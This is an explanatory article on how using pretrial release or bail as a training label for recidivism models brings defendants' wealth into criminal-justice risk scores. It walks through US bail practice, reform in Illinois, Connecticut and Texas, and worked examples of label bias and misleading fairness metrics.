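# Bail release as a label for recidivism: how a proxy outcome brings wealth into criminal-justice prediction

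## Crime, arrest and release: what criminal-justice data record

Criminal courts in the United States use statistical tools to estimate the risk of recidivism, which means committing a new offence after an earlier arrest, conviction or release. These tools, called risk assessment instruments, combine facts about a defendant, such as age and number of earlier arrests, into a score that estimates the chance of a new arrest, a missed court date or a similar outcome. One widely discussed instrument is COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe. According to *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021), COMPAS predicts the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend, and judges or parole officers may use its scores in decisions about release before trial.

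Developers train recidivism models on the records of past defendants. Each record has inputs, called features, and a label, the outcome the model learns to predict. No one has a full record of who reoffended, so developers must use an outcome that an institution recorded. One option is a release label, which marks whether a defendant went free before trial, typically on bail (a court's permission to remain free until trial, often in exchange for money). A model trained on this label learns to predict a mix of judges' trust in defendants and defendants' ability to pay.

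COMPAS is also the name of a dataset, which can be confusing. The widely used COMPAS file, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016, uses rearrest as its label. Another dataset explicitly uses bail as its label, and the task is to sort defendants into "bail" and "no bail".

### One defendant, from alleged offence to possible rearrest

Suppose somebody steals tools from a parked van. The owner must first decide whether to call the police. In *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, the report on that year's national victim survey, Tapp and Coen (2025) estimate that the police heard of about 30% of property victimizations and 48% of violent ones. The share varies a lot by offence. It was 75% for motor vehicle theft but 25% for the survey's catch-all category of other theft, which would include the tools. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisal, think it trivial or expect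 the police to do nothing. If the van's owner doesn't report the theft, there will usually be no official record of it.

If the owner does call, an officer writes an incident report and the police look for a suspect, but often they find nobody. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 17.4% of reported property crimes and 47.4% of reported violent crimes in 2025, either by arrest or by "exceptional means" (when something outside police control, such as the suspect's death, rules out an arrest). These figures and the survey's each show a point at which a large share of offences drops out of the data, but multiplying them together would be a mistake because the two sources cover different offences and years.

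Suppose the police arrest a man named Reed. Staff at the station or jail book him, creating a formal record of the arrest with his personal information, fingerprints and mug shot, according to OpenWA's open textbook chapter *Criminal Justice System Process*. If Reed has been arrested before, booking updates his existing record, according to Oxford University Press' *Interactive Flowchart*, and his count of prior arrests goes up by one. The record establishes that the police arrested Reed, but not that he committed a crime. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics notes in *The Justice System* that police sometimes arrest a suspect and later determine that no crime took place.

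The prosecutor then decides whether to charge Reed, and the authorities must let him go if he isn't charged. If he is, a charging document enters the court file, and it may list a different offence from the arrest record. At an initial appearance, a judge or magistrate then tells Reed the charges and decides whether there is probable cause to detain him.

The court may decide on pretrial release at this hearing, though it can also decide later or change its decision. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) describes the judge's task as forecasting whether the defendant, if released, will fail to appear for trial and whether the police will arrest him for a new crime before then. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, courts often base their view on the defendant's drug use, residence,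 employment and family ties. The judge may release Reed on his own recognizance (a promise to return, without payment), put him in the custody of a third party, attach conditions such as periodic drug tests, or require a financial bond, which is money bail. The court's order records the type of release and any sum. The jail separately logs when Reed leaves, if he does. If the judge sets a sum that Reed cannot raise, the court's order may list a type of release even though the jail has logged none.

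The case then continues for weeks or months. If Reed is out and misses a court date, the clerk records a failure to appear, whatever his reason. If the police arrest him again, the second booking record counts as a rearrest. Meanwhile, the case moves to the trial court through a grand jury's indictment or a prosecutor's written accusation. Reed pleads guilty, or a judge or jury decides the case, and the court records the result. Some jurisdictions let defendants, often those with no criminal record, complete a programme such as drug treatment, after which the court may drop the charges or expunge the record.

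Recidivism statistics come from the same kinds of records. The Bureau of Justice Statistics estimates that about half of people leaving state prison will return, but people can be returned for breaching parole conditions as well as for a new crime. It also reports that people with more prior arrests were more likely to be arrested again, which is a correlation between earlier and later police records.

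### Constructs and proxies

Suresh and Guttag define terms for the difference between such records and what a developer wants to predict. A construct is a concept that nobody can observe or encode directly, and a proxy is a concrete measurement chosen to approximate it. For example, a credit score is often used as a proxy for creditworthiness. In Reed's case, the construct is whether he would commit a new offence if the court released him, and a proxy label is whichever recorded outcome a developer trains on instead. Measurement bias is the systematic error that enters when people choose, collect or compute features and labels.

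They list three ways a proxy can go wrong. It may oversimplify, as when a college measures student success by grade point average alone. The method of measurement may vary between groups. For example, a company that monitors the workers at one factory more closely will find more errors there, and may then monitor them even more. The accuracy of measurement may also vary, as when doctors miss a condition more often in some groups of patients. Their criminal-justice example is the use of arrests to measure crime. Police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the relationship between crime and arrest is different for people who live there.

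Some labels are human judgements. Suresh and Guttag mention diagnoses and recruiters' ratings of applicants, and release before trial is also a judgement. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, a study of fairness methods under EU discrimination law, that a model trained to predict past hiring decisions will reproduce whatever prejudice the recruiters had.

Collecting more data does not help with this, because the same process turns the construct into the proxy in every record. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a man who builds a hiring model on human ratings and notices that it rarely rates women as suitable. He gathers many more examples of women but sees no change. Similarly, a developer with ten times as many bail records would get a more precise model, but it would still predict bail rather than recidivism.

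### Noise and bias in a label

Label bias is measurement bias in the label, meaning that the proxy differs from the construct by more than random noise. If the error rate also differs between groups, such as poor and better-off defendants, the error is called differential.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Take 1,000 poor and 1,000 better-off defendants, and suppose that 200 people in each group would reoffend. The label should mark those 200 as high risk. A noisy label gets a random 10% of everybody wrong. A biased label does the same with one exception: among poor defendants who would not reoffend, it wrongly marks 30%, say because they could not pay for their release and the developer treats detention as a sign of risk. The numbers of people with a high-risk mark are then as follows, with those who would reoffend first in each sum and those who would not second:

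- Noisy label: 180 + 80 = 260 poor defendants, and 180 + 80 = 260 better-off ones.
- Biased label: 180 + 240 = 420 poor defendants, and 180 + 80 = 260 better-off ones.

The noisy label distorts the rate of reoffending but preserves the order of defendants by risk. The true rate here is 20%, and the noisy label gives 26%. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in an earlier version of their paper titled *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, write that if measurement adds only random noise, a model with enough data will converge to the parameters that correct measurements would have given. That claim is too strong for a yes-or-no label, as the change in the rate shows. The order stays the same because a defendant whose true chance of reoffending is *p* has a chance of 0.1 + 0.8*p* of getting the high-risk mark, which rises with *p* in the same way for everybody.

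Under the biased label the formula for poor defendants becomes 0.3 + 0.6*p*, while for better-off defendants it stays at 0.1 + 0.8*p*. So a poor defendant with no chance at all of reoffending comes out at 30%, level with a better-off defendant whose true chance is 25%. (This assumes that the model's inputs let it tell the two groups apart. An address or an employment history may be enough.)

The labels show a rate of 42% against 26%, but not whether poor defendants reoffend more often or are mislabeled more often. As Weerts and colleagues point out more generally, the data alone do not settle this question. Answering it requires outside evidence about how the labels were produced.

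Testing the model will not expose the problem either, if the test uses the same label. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, take their main example from health care, where Obermeyer and colleagues had examined a model that predicted patients' medical spending as a stand-in for their need for care. It estimated spending well for all groups. Yet at the same score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients, and a check against spending would have missed that. (Mhasawade and colleagues reserve the term "label bias" for cases like this one, where the relation between proxy and construct differs between groups. An arrest record that missed half of all offences in every group alike would fall outside their definition, though it would still be systematically too low.)

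### A decision, a recorded event and a behaviour

A dataset on defendants might be about release, rearrest or reoffending, and people often confuse the three. Release is a court's decision, which under money bail takes effect only when somebody pays. Rearrest is an action that the police take and record, while reoffending is something the defendant does. A released defendant may obey the law, commit a crime without the police ever finding out, or be arrested for something he did not do.

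Those last two possibilities are the known weakness of rearrest as a label. Coston and colleagues define a model as valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. They warn that a model that looks accurate at predicting rearrest may be quite inaccurate at predicting actual crime, because a large body of research has found racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that occur at similar rates across racial groups.

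The problem affects both the inputs to COMPAS, which include prior arrests, and the evaluation of its scores, since anyone who checks them against later conduct has to rely on rearrest. It also affects the well-known finding that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, because "wrongly" here means that no rearrest followed. Suresh and Guttag acknowledged this in 2019, when they named rearrest as the proxy label in that evaluation. Their 2021 text instead lists rearrest among the features of COMPAS, which looks like a mistake.

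Still, a rearrest for a new offence comes after the conduct it stands for and, when the police have the right person, results from that conduct. A release order comes before any new offence the model should predict. If the court orders Reed's release in May and he offends in June, the offence cannot have affected the order. The order therefore cannot record whether Reed reoffended, and at best records a forecast of whether he would.

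A label that precedes the outcome can still be useful. Mhasawade and colleagues distinguish downstream proxies, which the outcome causes, from upstream proxies, which help cause the outcome. High blood pressure, for example, would be a fairly good upstream proxy for a later stroke. Release fits this pattern badly. Its direct effect on offending outside jail, if any, is to make such offending possible, yet a developer who uses release as a label for low risk treats it as a sign that a person is less likely to offend.

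Release is linked to low risk through the judge's forecast, which covers more than crime. The Bureau of Justice Statistics notes that bail traditionally served to ensure that defendants returned for trial, although many jurisdictions now also let courts detain people accused of serious offences whom they consider dangerous. A judge may therefore jail a defendant who seems harmless but likely to leave the state. If release is the label, that defendant enters the training data as a probable reoffender.

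## How money affects who is released before trial

A judge's forecast alone determines whether a defendant is released only when the judge releases him outright or refuses bail. If the judge sets bail at $6,000 for Reed, the man accused of stealing the tools, Reed is released only if he or somebody he knows can pay it. Another defendant who seems equally risky to the judge and gets the same bail may pay it and go home the same day, while Reed waits in jail for months.

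### From arrest to release

Money can matter before a judge is involved. Some jurisdictions use bail schedules, which fix a sum for each offence, and a defendant with enough cash can pay it and leave. (The think tank R Street Institute's *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) includes replacing schedules with individual review among its reforms.) In the Miami-Dade County court records studied in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018), 30% of defendants posted bail straight after arrest and never had a bail hearing, so their release labels don't reflect a judge's forecast.

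Other defendants see a judge for a few minutes, typically within 24 to 48 hours of arrest. *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (Williams and Kolter, 2021) reports that the hearing in Philadelphia is usually a video call of one to three minutes. Judges take jobs and housing into account, so wealth already affects the decision at this stage. A steady job and a fixed address may well be good signs that somebody will come back to court, but poor defendants are less likely to have them.

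Besides recognizance and non-monetary conditions, Pennsylvania magistrates can choose among three kinds of release that involve a sum of money. Nominal bail costs perhaps a dollar, with another person or an organisation standing as surety. Under unsecured bail, the defendant owes the full sum only if he misses court. Only monetary bail keeps a defendant in jail until someone pays a substantial sum. Because all three are called bail, a record that a defendant "got bail" may mean that he paid nothing, that he paid $5,000, or that he is still in jail because he couldn't pay. Judges can also refuse bail, mainly for the most serious charges, such as murder.

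Once a judge sets bail, the defendant can pay the full amount to the court, which returns it if he attends his hearings. In some places he can instead leave a deposit with the court, often 10%, and get most of it back. He can also use a bail bondsman, a business that guarantees the full amount for a fee. The fee is typically 10% of the bail, and the bondsman keeps it even if the client attends every hearing (Rabuy and Kopf, *Detaining the Poor*, 2016). According to The Bail Project's *The Notebook* (2025), bondsmen may also require a co-signer or collateral, and only the United States and the Philippines allow the business.

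A bondsman can be liable for the rest of the bail if the client disappears, so he has some reason to turn away people who seem likely to flee. Who is released at the payment stage may therefore partly depend on risk too. But a co-signer who owns a house protects the bondsman however risky the client is.

Researchers cannot always tell from their data who was released. Williams and Kolter had no jail records, so they counted a defendant as detained if the court docket listed his bail as "set" rather than "posted". Arnold and colleagues found that about 4% of the defendants listed as detained in their data had a new arrest before their case ended, which should be impossible if they were in jail.

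### The release rate in one city

In *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) separate judges' decisions from defendants' payments by reporting how many defendants were given bail and how many of those got out. They started with a random sample of 200,000 cases from a large urban prosecutor's office and kept 165,000 adult cases from 2010 to 2015 that involved nonviolent offences and had complete records. The sample leaves out defendants who took a plea deal at their first hearing, since they needed no release decision. Judges released 69% of the defendants on recognizance and set bail for the other 31%. Of those with bail, 45% eventually got out.

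The overall release rate is the share released on recognizance plus the share who had bail set and got out:

0.69 + (0.31 × 0.45) = 0.69 + 0.14 = 0.83

The share who stayed in jail with bail set is 0.31 × 0.55 = 0.17, or roughly 28,000 of the 165,000 cases.

The data have no category for defendants whom a judge refused to release on any terms. Everybody who stayed in jail had a price on his release. Suppose the judges had made exactly the same decisions, but nobody could pay. The release rate would have been 69%. If everybody could pay, it would have been 100%. So the release rate could have fallen anywhere in a range of 31 percentage points without any change in what judges thought of the defendants. (In practice, judges who knew that everybody could pay might have set higher sums.)

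The same calculation gives very different results elsewhere. Rabuy and Kopf report that 34% of felony defendants in large urban counties stayed in jail in 2009 because they could not post bail. The Week's *The grotesque criminalization of poverty in America* (2016) adds that courts denied bail to 4% and released about a quarter without it, while 38% paid. Williams and Kolter collected Pennsylvania court dockets from 2016 to 2019, with 35,345 usable cases from Allegheny County and 20,072 from Philadelphia. The table shows the posting rates in their data as shares of the defendants with cash bail.

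| Cases | Released without money bail | Given money bail | Of those, got out | Overall release rate | Share of released defendants who had money bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large city, nonviolent charges, 2010–2015 | 69% | 31% | 45% | 83% | 17% |
| Allegheny County, 2016–2019 | 66% | 34% | 56% | 85% | 22% |
| Philadelphia, 2016–2019 | 23% | 77% | 48% | 60% | 61% |
| Large urban counties, felony charges, 2009 | 24% | 72% | 53% | 62% | 61% |

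About one in six released defendants had money bail in the city that Jung and colleagues studied, compared with three in five in Philadelphia. A release label would therefore depend much more on payment in Philadelphia than in the first city, where it would mostly reflect judges' trust. Part of the difference comes from the kinds of cases. Felonies make up 87% of the Philadelphia cases and 32% of those from Allegheny County.

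### Bail amounts, fees and incomes

In Arnold and colleagues' data from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, the median bail was $6,000. Defendants typically had to put up 10%, or $600 at the median, yet only 57% met the conditions.

Rabuy and Kopf compared bail with income nationally, using a Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of people in local jails. They looked at people aged 23 to 39 who had bail set but remained in jail. This group's median income before jail was $15,109 a year in 2015 dollars, a little under half that of people of similar ages outside jail. The median bail nationally was $10,000, or about eight months of that income. About 37% of the group earned less than $10,000 a year.

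Most people don't need the full amount, so the bondsman's fee is a fairer comparison. On $10,000 bail, the fee would be about $1,000, or 24 days of the median income in this group. Someone with savings could pay that, but many people have none. The Bail Project, a charity that pays people's bail, estimates that roughly a third of people cannot come up with even $400. In its study of people jailed in Tulsa, 4% paid their bail in full and nearly half bought a bond.

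The survey behind these comparisons dates from 2002, and Rabuy and Kopf estimated annual income by multiplying each person's income in the month before arrest by twelve, which is rough for anyone with irregular work. A more serious weakness is that the survey covers only people in jail. The figures show that those who failed to pay bail were poor compared with the general population, but not whether they were poorer than defendants who paid. If those who paid were nearly as poor, income would explain less of who got out than the figures suggest.

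The size of the bail also matters. Nam-Sonenstein (2024) uses 2009 data to put the median felony bail for defendants who stayed in jail at $25,000. This is higher than the national median of $10,000, which is consistent with larger sums keeping more people in jail.

Release can also depend on whether a defendant's relatives have money. More than 80% of felony defendants cannot afford a private lawyer, and many rely on relatives for bail money, according to the Safety and Justice Challenge (2024). Those relatives are usually in the same financial position as the defendant, but not always. A penniless 19-year-old whose aunt owns a home may be released, while an older man who earns more but has no family nearby stays in jail. A developer who added each defendant's income to the data would still not account for the family's ability to pay.

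### Racial differences in bail and payment

Arnold and colleagues analysed 162,836 cases from Philadelphia (2010–2014) and 93,417 from Miami-Dade (2006–2014). Black defendants were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to get money bail and 2.4 points more likely to stay in jail. Among those who got money bail, the average amount was $9,923 higher for Black defendants. This gap is larger than the median bail, so a few very large amounts probably account for much of it.

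These raw differences don't account for charges or criminal records. Both this paper and Williams and Kolter's also estimate how judges treat Black and white defendants of equal risk, and both conclude that judges are harsher on Black defendants. Williams and Kolter find this for nearly all of the 50 busiest magistrates in their data.

Money bail might detain more Black defendants than white defendants given the same kind of order, for example if judges overestimate what Black defendants can afford. Arnold and colleagues tested this in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, so some defendants get money bail only because they came before a strict judge. Among these borderline defendants, money bail reduced the chance of release by nearly the same amount for Black and white people.

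That is decent evidence against a racial gap in payment for borderline cases in those two places. But the analysis excluded the 30% of Miami-Dade defendants who paid before any hearing. It also compares racial averages, so rich and poor defendants of the same race may still have fared very differently. National incomes suggest that the same sum is harder for Black defendants to raise than for white defendants. Among men who failed to make bail, Rabuy and Kopf found a median income of $11,275 for Black men and $18,283 for white men. A $1,000 fee is 32 days' income at the Black median and 20 days' at the white median.

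### High bail as a signal of risk

A defender of using release as a label could argue that money matters little, because judges set high bail for people they consider dangerous or likely to flee. Those who stay in jail would then mostly be the people judges wanted there.

Arnold and colleagues describe recognizance as the option for low-risk defendants, with conditions or money for riskier ones. The figures from Jung and colleagues fit that description. They report that 15% of defendants on recognizance missed a court date, against 9% of those with bail set. But the 9% must include people who stayed in jail and had no chance to miss a date, because otherwise the numbers don't add up to the paper's overall rate of 13%. Only 45% of defendants with bail set got out, and dividing 9% by 45% gives a rate of 20% for that group. They therefore missed court more often than defendants on recognizance,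 even though many of them had money at stake.

Some judges use bail to detain people. In a lawsuit over misdemeanour bail in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, the trial court concluded that hearing officers knew poor people would stay in jail if required to pay up front. Williams and Kolter cite the ruling as evidence against money bail, but it is also the best evidence for reading detention as a deliberate judgement about the defendant. However, this method works only on people without money. If an officer wants to hold two people and requires $1,000 from each, but only one has the money, that person can pay and leave while the other stays in jail.

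To detain people reliably by price, a judge would have to know what each of them could raise. Williams and Kolter think this unlikely in a hearing of one to three minutes. The sums themselves also look erratic. They picked out defendants with similar characteristics who faced felony drug charges before the five busiest magistrates, and found that bail varied too widely for them to estimate what a given defendant's amount would have been. They left amounts out of their model for that reason. (Magistrates may have reacted to details that the dockets omit, so not all of this variation has to be arbitrary.)

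The choice between recognizance and bail is also only loosely related to risk. Jung and colleagues built a checklist that scores a defendant's risk of missing court from age and earlier missed court dates. An 18-year-old who has missed four dates gets 18 points, the maximum, while a 60-year-old who has missed one gets 6. Yet judges released about 50% of both young defendants with four or more missed dates and older defendants with one. Only defendants with no missed dates were released at a clearly different rate. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants and others just 50%, so a defendant's label depended a good deal on which judge was on duty. The law in that jurisdiction did not let judges consider public safety, so the label is even less informative about new crimes.

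A bail amount, even an erratic one, partly reflects the judge's opinion of the defendant. A yes-or-no release label discards that information. It puts a defendant held on $500 bail in the same class as one held on $500,000, and a defendant who paid $50,000 in the same class as one the judge released with only a court date.

### The same label in different places and years

Every state used money bail to some extent until 18 September 2023, according to the Coalition to End Money Bond (2026), an Illinois campaign group. On that day Illinois abolished it. Until then, practice varied a great deal even within Illinois. In 2021, judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, released 60% of the 46,217 people charged without requiring payment and set money bail for 37%, according to the Loyola University Chicago Center for Criminal Justice. In Lake County the same year, the Loyola University Chicago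 Center for Criminal Justice counted 16% and 83%. (The Lake County figures cover only the 2,996 people who went through bond court. If the police had already let others go, the real gap would be smaller.)

The Loyola researchers classed everyone with money bail in Lake County as detained at the initial decision. Many would not have stayed in jail long, since a study of six counties by the same centre found that most people in jail were there only briefly before they paid (NPR Illinois, 2022). The label therefore depends on when someone records it. On the day of the hearing, 84% of Lake County's defendants would count as detained, but a few weeks later most of them might be listed as released.

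Since Illinois abolished cash bail, a defendant's savings no longer decide whether they are released before trial. Stemen and Griffin explain in *Some Observations* that the new law, the Pretrial Fairness Act, also bars detention in many cases and sets new standards of evidence for the rest. The Loyola centre estimates that 55% of the people charged in Cook County in 2021 would have been eligible for detention under the act. The other 45% would have been released because of the charge, whatever a judge thought of them.

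When Illinois law allows detention, a prosecutor still has to ask for it. The Loyola University Chicago Center for Criminal Justice found that, in domestic violence cases, counties varied widely in how often prosecutors filed detention petitions and how often judges granted them. Between 4% and 13% of these defendants were jailed before trial, depending on the county. Wealth now has little effect on the release label in Illinois, but prosecutors' policies affect it more than before.

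A year after the change, David Olson of the Loyola centre told an audience that jail populations had fallen a bit but the release rate probably hadn't changed dramatically, Capitol News Illinois reported. An earlier court order in Cook County, described in Chicago Appleseed's *“Bail Reform” Worked in Cook County*, required judges to set only bail amounts that defendants could afford. That order had a similar result, changing how defendants got out much more than how many did, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice*.

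The release rate can stay the same while the kinds of people released change. Before Illinois' Pretrial Fairness Act took effect, some people predicted that defendants who used to pay and leave quickly would now stay in jail until their cases ended, according to the Safety and Justice Challenge's *Looking Deeper at The First Four Months of Illinois’ Bail Reform*. If that has happened, and poorer defendants have been released in their place, a release recorded in 2022 could mean something different from one recorded in 2024, even if the release rate was the same in both years. Nobody can check this properly yet. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) reports that pretrial jailing remains below its 2023 level, but that state agencies have not published the statewide data the act requires.

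Connecticut kept money bail, but a 2017 law ended it for misdemeanours, except in cases of domestic violence or when a judge considers the defendant a serious risk. Whiting (2026), in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same*, reported an analysis by the Vera Institute of Justice, a research and advocacy organisation. The average number of people in jail awaiting trial was just under 4,000 in 2016, 3,600 in 2019 and 3,500 in June 2026. The median bail was $50,000, against about $5,000 in the other states that Vera examined. At a 10% fee, a bond for the median bail would cost $5,000 in Connecticut and about $500 in those other states.

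Some of that difference may result from the reform itself, because taking most misdemeanours out of the system leaves the more serious charges, for which bail is higher. A steady jail population also doesn't prove that the share of defendants who get out has stayed the same, because the population depends on how long people stay as well as on how many enter. The median stay was 42 days in Connecticut, compared with 16 in Allegheny County. Still, a Connecticut felony defendant who got out on the median bail must usually have had access to far more money than one in Kentucky, where Vera put the median for felonies at $5,000.

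In Texas, some rules now limit cash bail and others require it. A 2019 settlement of the Harris County lawsuit lets most people facing misdemeanour charges leave jail without paying. *Harris County's cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to end the settlement on 5 October 2026. But a 2021 state law requires people accused of violent crimes to pay cash to get out, and a 2025 law limits who can have low-cost or cashless bail. President Trump also issued an executive order against cashless bail in August 2025. A Houston defendant released on a shoplifting charge in late 2026 has therefore probably paid nothing, while one released on a robbery charge has probably had to pay, yet both would have the same release label.

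## What a model learns when release stands for low risk

Under money bail, a defendant stays in jail when a judge sets a sum and nobody pays it. A model trained on release learns the product of the probabilities of these two events.

### The formula for the release label

Let *x* stand for everything about a defendant and his case that affects the judge's decision, such as the charge and any missed court dates, and let *b(x)* be the probability that the judge sets money bail. Let *s* be the defendant's wealth, including whatever his relatives would put up, and let *p(s)* be the probability that he raises the money. Then:

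P(not released) = *b(x)* × (1 − *p(s)*)

Suppose judges set bail for half of the defendants with Reed's charge and record. If Reed has a 30% chance of raising the money, his chance of staying in jail is 0.5 × 0.7 = 35%. For someone with the same charge and record but an 80% chance of raising the money, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%.

With enough data, a model trained to predict non-release gives each defendant a score roughly equal to the share of similar past defendants who stayed in jail, which is this product. The chance of reoffending is not one of its terms and can affect the score only through *b(x)*, if judges set bail more often for people who would reoffend. Because the two terms multiply, the judge's opinion affects the score less the richer the defendant is, and a defendant who can always pay scores zero regardless of that opinion.

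The formula assumes that judges never deny bail. When they do, the label also includes detentions that money could not have prevented, so wealth matters less than the formula implies. The correction is often small, because courts in large urban counties denied bail to about 4% of felony defendants in 2009.

The formula also assumes that, among equally wealthy defendants, the ability to pay is unrelated to risk. This is more doubtful, because judges may set higher bail for people who worry them, and bondsmen may turn away clients who seem likely to flee. To the extent that they do, non-payment is a sign of risk and the label is somewhat better than the formula implies. But a judge can use bail this way only if he knows how much the defendant can raise, which Williams and Kolter consider unlikely in such short hearings.

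### Two groups with the same risk

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 poor defendants and 200 of 1,000 better-off defendants would reoffend if released. The judges have some skill and treat both groups alike, setting bail for 70% of the people who would reoffend and 32.5% of the others. Among defendants with bail set, 30% of the poor and 80% of the better-off can pay.

| | Poor | Better-off |
|---|---|---|
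| All defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend if released | 200 | 200 |
| Have money bail | 400 | 400 |
| Stay in jail | 280 | 80 |
| Stay in jail, would reoffend | 98 | 28 |
| Stay in jail, would not reoffend | 182 | 52 |
| Go free | 720 | 920 |
| Go free, would reoffend | 102 | 172 |

In this example, 28% of poor defendants and 8% of better-off defendants are not released, although the two groups are equally risky and the judges treated them alike. The gap equals the share of defendants given money bail times the difference in payment rates, or 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percentage points. It therefore grows with the use of money bail. With the same payment rates, the gap would be about 16 points in the city that Jung and colleagues studied, where judges set bail for 31% of defendants.

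The label's error rate differs by wealth. Among people who would not reoffend, 22.75% of the poor stay in jail (182 of 800), compared with 6.5% of the better-off (52 of 800). Even among better-off people who would reoffend, only 14% stay in jail (28 of 200). A model that could tell the groups apart would therefore give a poor defendant who would not reoffend a higher risk score than a better-off one who would, even if its inputs included who would reoffend.

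Among released defendants, 14.2% of the poor (102 of 720) would reoffend, compared with 18.7% of the better-off (172 of 920). Because release depended partly on money, some harmless poor people stayed in jail and some riskier better-off people went free. Of the 800 people assigned bail, 35% would reoffend, and the rate is the same among the 360 who fail to pay. Choosing which 360 to jail by lottery would therefore, on average, protect the public just as well.

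The label in the invented example is biased even though the judges have no prejudice, so replacing them with fairer judges would change nothing. Prejudice is the usual worry about training on human decisions, and Rambachan and Roth (2019) analyse it in *Bias In, Bias Out?* with a model of police searches. An officer searches a pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband exceeds some threshold, and a prejudiced officer uses a lower threshold for Black pedestrians. Rambachan and Roth prove that if an algorithm learns to predict the officer's decision to search, more prejudice never lowers, and generally raises, the scores of Black pedestrians. Their simulation with New York stop-and-frisk records gave the expected result. Training on what the searches found can have the opposite effect, depending on whose outcomes are missing. The result for search decisions also applies to judges who set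 bail too readily for one group, because *b(x)* is then higher for that group.

### Fairness tests against the wrong outcome

Developers often check a model by comparing its error rates between groups. One common standard is equalized odds, which *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) defines as equal true positive and false positive rates. A risk model meets this standard if it flags the same share of truly high-risk people in every group and wrongly flags the same share of everyone else in each group.

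A classifier that reproduced the release label perfectly would flag only the 280 poor and 80 better-off defendants who stay in jail. The table compares its error rates measured against the label with those measured against reoffending.

| | Poor | Better-off |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, judged by the release label | 0% | 0% |
| Missed, judged by the release label | 0% | 0% |
| Wrongly flagged, judged by reoffending | 22.75% | 6.5% |
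| Missed, judged by reoffending | 51% | 86% |

The classifier passes the test against the label because its error rates are zero for both poor and better-off people. Measured against actual reoffending, it wrongly flags poor people who would not reoffend three and a half times as often as better-off people who would not, and it misses far more of the better-off people who would reoffend.

Lum and Shah (2019), in *Measures of Fairness for New York City's Supervised Release Risk Assessment Tool*, make the same point about rearrest. In their hypothetical, half of Black and half of white defendants reoffend, but the police rearrest all of the Black reoffenders and only half of the white ones. A tool that predicts rearrest perfectly would flag 50% of Black defendants and 25% of white ones. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, describe the general problem that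 a classifier fitted to a biased outcome can seem to satisfy a fairness metric because the metric has inherited the bias. Coston and colleagues therefore treat validity as a precondition for fairness, since equal error rates are reassuring only if the errors are measured against the right outcome.

Some tests would miss the problem even if the developer knew who would reoffend. Predictive parity, for instance, requires that flagged people reoffend at the same rate in every group. In the example, the rate is 35% in both groups, because those who could not pay were a random subset of the people judges had singled out. The problem shows up among unflagged people, who reoffend at 14.2% in one group and 18.7% in the other.

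Demographic parity, a cruder test, compares the share of each group that the model flags. It doesn't use the outcome, so a bad label can't hide the gap between 28% and 8%. Fawkes and colleagues examined several fairness metrics on 14 datasets and found demographic parity the most robust to measurement error and predictive parity the most fragile. But the gap alone doesn't show whether poor defendants are riskier or the label is biased.

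Nobody can fill in the table of errors for real defendants, because those who stay in jail have no chance to reoffend outside it. Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, estimated something close to it for 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia. Their data did not record who later reoffended or missed court, so they treated the court's detention decision and a risk tool's recommendation as error-prone measurements of that outcome. Courts detained 52% of the defendants, while the model estimated that 18% would have reoffended or missed court. Among people who would have done neither, it estimated that courts detained 39.7% of white defendants and 51.4% of Black defendants.

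Those estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model lets the courts' error rates differ by race but not by wealth, and it treats unemployment only as a possible cause of reoffending or missing court. If some unemployed defendants stayed in jail because they couldn't pay bail, the model would count their detention as evidence that unemployed people are riskier. It estimates that unemployment roughly doubles the odds of pretrial failure, but some of the increase may reflect unpaid bail rather than true risk.

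### How wealth enters without an income column

Leaving income out of the features may not solve the problem. The model then cannot learn each person's chance of paying, but it still learns *b(x)* multiplied by the average rate of non-payment among people with the same recorded features, and those features may be good predictors of wealth.

Suppose the 2,000 defendants in the example live in two districts of equal size. In the northern district 80% are poor, and in the southern one 20% are. The average rate of non-payment is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60% in the north and 30% in the south. If postcode is the only feature, the model gives northerners a score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% and southerners 12%. Northerners look twice as risky, although 20% of defendants would reoffend in each district.

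Leaving out income narrows the gap between the average scores of poor and better-off defendants, from 28% and 8% to 21.6% and 14.4%. But it shifts part of the error onto better-off defendants who live among poor ones. A better-off defendant in the north now scores 24% instead of 8%, because so many of his neighbours could not pay bail.

Adding more features brings the original gap back. In the northern district, a defendant with a steady job is more likely to be able to pay bail than one who has been unemployed for a long time. As the developer adds such details, the model identifies poor defendants more accurately, and the scores return towards 28% and 8%. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists employment status and vocational background among the typical inputs to risk tools.

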